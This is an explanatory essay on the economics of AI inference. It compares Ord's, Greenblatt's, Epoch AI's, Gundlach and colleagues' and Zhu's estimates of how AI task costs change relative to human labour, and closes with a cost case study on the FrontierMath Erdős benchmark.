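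Ord couldn't use METR's total spending directly, because METR lets each model run until its performance levels off, and sometimes far beyond that point. He instead used METR's chart of time horizon against cost for GPT-5 and several other models. Both axes are logarithmic, so all points with the same hourly cost lie on a straight line with a slope of 1. For each model, he found the cheapest such line that touches its curve and called the point of contact the model's "sweet spot". Up to that point, doubling the budget more than doubles the length of task the model can do, but returns diminish beyond it. He also marked a "saturation point", where 10% more spending lengthens the horizon by only 1%.

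At their most cost-effective task lengths, Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $0.40 an hour and o3 cost $40, compared with about $120 for a human engineer. Costs were much higher near the models' limits. Grok 4 cost $13 an hour at the start of its plateau. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour tasks. o3 cost $350 an hour on 1.5-hour tasks, its full horizon, or $525 per attempt. Half of those attempts failed, so each success cost about $1,050, compared with $180 in wages for a human engineer.

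Models with longer horizons tended to cost more per hour, both at their sweet spots and at their saturation points. Ord calls this "moderate evidence" that hourly costs are rising exponentially. If they are, METR's trend partly reflects unsustainable spending, and practical uses of agents will fall further behind it.

Ord acknowledges that the evidence is noisy. The chart covers only a few models, and METR seems to have estimated the OpenAI models' prices from o1's. Some models also didn't submit their answers until the last moment, which makes their curves jump at the end and obscures where the plateau begins. Ord didn't calculate a trend line or plot hourly cost against release date.

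The missing dates are a serious gap, because comparing models without their release dates can't show change over time. His own figures even include a counterexample. GPT-5 came out after o3 and could do longer tasks, yet its hourly cost on two-hour tasks was about a third of o3's on 1.5-hour tasks.

### Greenblatt's distinction

Ryan Greenblatt replied to this argument in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*. He accepts that models now use far more compute per task. But larger tasks also take people more hours, so he counts the increase as inference scaling only if the model's cost rises relative to the cost of a human doing the same task.

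Suppose last year's best model did one-hour tasks for $6 each, and a person charges $120 an hour. The model costs 5% as much as the person. If this year's model does four-hour tasks for $24 each, the cost per task has quadrupled but is still 5% of the person's, and the same kind of progress could continue indefinitely without making AI more expensive than people. If the four-hour tasks cost $240 each instead, the share has risen to 50%, and another tenfold rise would make the model five times as expensive as the person.

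Greenblatt pictures this as a frontier that shows AI's time horizon at each budget, meaning the longest tasks it can complete with a 50% success rate. The frontier is straight where AI costs grow in step with human costs, then flattens as described earlier. A better model moves the whole frontier slightly towards lower costs and extends the straight part to longer tasks.

The two kinds of progress are easier to tell apart when the horizontal axis shows cost as a fraction of human cost. The straight part of the frontier becomes almost vertical, since the fraction barely changes as tasks get longer. A new model that reaches higher on this part can do longer tasks at the same relative cost, while one that mainly extends the frontier to the right lets users spend more relative to the cost of a person.

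Greenblatt suspects that progress in 2025 was mostly of the first kind, with exceptions such as the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad. His plots aren't evidence for this, because he says in the post that he made up the data to illustrate what he expected.

Ord and Greenblatt use related measures, since dividing Ord's hourly cost by a person's hourly wage gives Greenblatt's fraction. Ord also says that if tasks get three times as long each year and cost three times as much, AI stays at the same multiple of human cost. The two writers disagree about whether and how that multiple has changed.

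Beyond the straight part, GPT-5's cost per task rose from about $10 for 45-minute tasks to $240 for two-hour tasks. Cost rose about 25 times while task length rose 2.7 times, so the horizon grew roughly as the cube root of spending. Greenblatt guessed the same rate for work that is easy to check.

### What would decide between them

The analysis of METR's data described earlier favours Greenblatt, but it leaves out the cost of failed attempts, which users also pay.

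A better test would run leading models from several years on tasks with known human costs. It would cap spending on each task at, say, 1%, 10% and 100% of the human cost, count failed attempts, and use prices at each model's release. If the time horizon at the 10% cap grew as fast as the headline horizon, Greenblatt would be right. If the headline horizon grew fourfold a year and the capped horizon only twofold, half the growth on a logarithmic scale would have come from spending a larger fraction of the human cost.

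The usual ways of reporting results don't provide this. METR describes two. One gives the score at which a model levels off, which is undefined if the model keeps improving. The other gives the spending needed to reach a fixed score, which is infinite if the model can't reach it. The second is good for tracking how quickly old capabilities get cheaper, but it can't show whether new ones are getting more expensive relative to human labor.

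METR has also begun comparing costs on open-ended work. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test based on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR used interviews and an AI model's estimates to put the human effort behind each 1% speed-up at about 16 hours, or $2,500, but stressed that this figure is very uncertain. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on an already highly optimised record. By METR's estimate, $10,000 would have paid for about four 1% speed-ups by people. Most of the human time went into ideas that failed, so a fair comparison must also include the agents' failures.

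### The falling price of a fixed capability

Ord and Greenblatt both write about the newest models. In its reply to Ord, Epoch AI points out that all the models in his analysis were state of the art when released, so the analysis can't show how quickly the same work gets cheaper afterwards.

Its main example is the FrontierMath comparison of o4-mini and GPT-5.2 described earlier, in which the cost of reaching the same score fell roughly threefold in eight months. At that pace, the cost would fall about fivefold in a year, which is at the low end of Epoch AI's very rough estimate of 5 to 10 times a year.

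The cost of an answer is falling partly because developers can train small models to imitate the reasoning of large ones, better software and chips make each token cheaper to produce, and newer models can often reason more concisely. Epoch AI gives the example of a task that AI can first do for $50,000. At the faster rate, it would cost $5,000 after one year and $500 after two, compared with $10,000 and $2,000 at the slower rate.

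Epoch AI also cautions that models below a certain size may never be good general agents, however well they are trained. It adds that small models trained by imitation seem more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so the price of dependable work may be falling more slowly than the price of reaching a given benchmark score.

Gundlach and colleagues provide firmer numbers. They multiplied the tokens used on three benchmarks by the prices available between April 2024 and November 2025. They then estimated how fast the cost fell at a given score, using only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost:

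| Benchmark | Yearly fall in cost at a fixed score | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3 times | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 11.7 times | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7 times | 0.7 to 32 |

The SWE-bench Verified data include only 13 observations and are consistent with no fall in cost. On GPQA Diamond, costs fell by a factor of about 31 a year for the highest range of scores but only 1.7 for the lowest. Much of the fall seems to come from technical progress. After adjusting for competition and cheaper hardware, Gundlach and colleagues attribute about a threefold fall each year to better algorithms.

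Over the same period, the cost of running whichever model held the record rose by a factor of 3 to 18 per year. This range is rough because the sample has only five to seven record-setting models per benchmark. Both trends can hold at once. In the paper's example, inference gets ten times cheaper but the next small improvement takes 100 times as much of it, so the record-setting run costs ten times as much as before.

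#### Higher spending and benchmark progress

Gundlach and colleagues also estimated how much slower progress would have been at constant spending. Among the most cost-effective models on GPQA Diamond, log-odds rose by 1.30 a year, or by 0.68 with spending held fixed, so about half the progress was associated with higher spending. Holding spending fixed made much less difference on OTIS Mock AIME, where the yearly gain fell from 2.6 to 2.2, and on SWE-bench Verified, where it fell from 1.10 to 0.89. They suggest that RL may have improved maths and coding without directly raising inference costs.

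This seems to contradict Ord, who attributed 92% of Claude's gain on OTIS Mock AIME to longer thinking. But in the same regressions, a given percentage increase in spending was associated with a rise in log-odds about 2.6 times as large on OTIS Mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond. Spending evidently mattered more for maths, but it made less difference to the trend because spending on maths grew only about a quarter as fast from year to year. Models can also write more tokens for the same money if each token gets cheaper, so stable spending doesn't rule out longer thinking.

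#### Prices across the whole market

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, measures price changes across the whole market, while the other studies track the cheapest way to reach a given score. Zhu combined 21,024 posted prices with estimates of each model's capability from public benchmarks. At constant capability, the price per token fell about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. All of the fall came from new models that were more capable than older ones at similar prices. The price at constant capability didn't fall between January and July 2026.

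A user cares more about the price of a finished task than the price per token, since a cheap model that writes ten times as much may save nothing. Zhu reported a result on this in the August version of the paper but withdrew it in the November revision. The main estimate is now that the price of a finished task falls 38% a year, but the interval runs from a roughly fourfold fall to nearly a doubling. The interval is wide mainly because Artificial Analysis measured each model's token use only once, in summer 2026, and Zhu had to apply those counts to earlier months.

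The inconclusive result doesn't refute the faster estimates. Zhu cites *The plunging price of thought* (2026), in which Emberson and Roodman of Epoch AI estimate that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Zhu's per-task data cover only 14 of the 87 models behind that trend.

The highest estimate here of how fast costs fall comes from *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months*, a forum post based on two coding benchmarks. Halving every two months means a 64-fold fall in a year.

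| Source | What stays fixed | Yearly fall in cost |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu | Capability, averaged over the market (price per token) | 1.7 times |
| Epoch AI | Benchmark score | 5 to 10 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Benchmark score, cost-effective models | 4.7 to 11.7 times |
| Emberson and Roodman | Performance, by the cheapest route | 13 times |
| *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months* | Score on coding benchmarks | 64 times |

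A reasonable working estimate is that the cost of an answer falls by a factor of five to ten a year for someone who always switches to the cheapest adequate model. Users who stay with one model save much less, because providers rarely cut the price of an existing model. Zhu finds that the prices of individual models fell about 7% a year.

### Which trend wins

Suppose tokens per task rise tenfold a year, while the cost of a fixed capability falls 5 to 10 times. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the change in the bill only if the tenfold rise measures how many more tokens last year's models would have needed to do this year's tasks. The newer models' savings then reduce that larger requirement, and the result ranges from no change to a doubling.

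If the tenfold rise instead comes from counting the tokens each year's models actually write, dividing by 5 to 10 counts some of the savings twice. Any improvement in concise reasoning has already lowered this year's token count, and the fall in the cost of a fixed capability also includes it. The bill depends only on the token count and the price per token, so if the price stays the same, the bill rises tenfold.

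| Starting from $1 per answer | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| Same task, cost falls 10 times a year | $0.10 | $0.01 |
| Same task, cost falls 5 times a year | $0.20 | $0.04 |
| New tasks need 10 times as much from old models, cost falls 10 times | $1 | $1 |
| New tasks need 10 times as much from old models, cost falls 5 times | $2 | $4 |
| Actual tokens rise 10 times, price per token unchanged | $10 | $100 |

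On FrontierMath, tokens fell 8.6-fold while the price of each token nearly tripled, so cost fell about threefold. Dividing that lower cost by 8.6 for the shorter answers would count them twice and give a 26-fold saving. The threefold token savings that Ord found between generations of OpenAI models are also already part of the falling cost of a fixed capability, so they can't be counted as a further saving.

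In Gundlach and colleagues' data, the growing demand for tokens won at the frontier. If record-setting runs became 3 to 18 times as expensive each year while a fixed score became 5 to 10 times cheaper, the new scores would have cost 15 to 180 times as much at the previous year's efficiency. (Some of those scores may have been out of reach for older models at any price.)

A rising cost per task can still be good value if the tasks are also getting longer. If time horizons double every four months, they grow eightfold in a year. A tenfold rise in cost per task over the same year then raises the cost per hour of task length by only a quarter.

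A capability that is too expensive to use may not stay that way for long. If AI can first do a task at 30 times the human cost, and the price falls 5 to 10 times a year, AI becomes cheaper than a person after 1.5 to 2.1 years. Ord is therefore right to expect a delay between when models can do a task and when they are worth paying for. But each capability becomes affordable in time, and the delay grows only if new capabilities start at ever larger multiples of human cost.

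### When costly thinking is worth buying

Some answers are valuable enough to justify spending hundreds or thousands of dollars on thinking. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives an unusually complete account of the costs in one such case. The benchmark has 68 problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied, all unsolved in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose them for their difficulty and importance. A model must write a proof or disproof in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step.

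Each model got one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two, for $218 and $247. Four other models solved none. Astra's full run cost about $20,000, or $10,000 per solution.

Epoch AI then made more attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different setups. Astra solved three more problems, for a total of five, and overall spending passed $220,000. Spending rose about 11-fold, and the number of problems solved rose 2.5-fold. The score rose from 3% to 7%, or about 4 points per tenfold increase in spending.

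| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The successful attempts together cost less than $5,400, under 3% of the total. Nearly all the money went on failed attempts, including 172 at problems that Astra never solved. The price of a successful attempt therefore greatly understates the price of getting a solution, unless the buyer can tell in advance which problems the model can solve.

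For one attempt that costs c, succeeds with probability p and produces an answer worth V, the purchase makes sense if

pV > c.

Astra solved 2 of 68 problems in the capped run, or about 3%. A $300 attempt on a randomly chosen problem is therefore worth buying if a solution is worth more than about $10,000. After a few failures on the same problem, the buyer should lower the estimated chance of success, because the results suggest that Astra could solve some of these problems quite reliably and others hardly ever.

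Including the failures, the five solutions cost about $44,000 each. At Ord's figure of $120 an hour, that would pay for about nine weeks of an engineer's time. Bloom considers each of these problems worthy of a paper in a high-level journal, so the price looks reasonable to someone who wants progress on any of them. But it's a much worse deal for someone who needs one particular problem solved, because the odds against solving it were still more than ten to one after $220,000 had been spent.

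The Lean checker helps justify such spending, because no mathematician has to read the failed attempts. But it also makes each attempt harder, since the model must formalise its proof as well as find it. For another Erdős problem, an OpenAI model's proof took 18 pages in ordinary language and 1.2 million lines in Lean. Some problems may have gone unsolved at $300 only because of this extra work.

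A buyer could also wait. If costs keep falling 5- to 10-fold a year, solutions that cost $44,000 each would cost $4,400 to $8,800 a year later, so paying now makes sense only if having the answer a year earlier is worth the difference. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 17 of the 68 problems had been solved by 29 October, many of them in a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. A buyer who only wanted the answers to those problems could have had them for free within two months.
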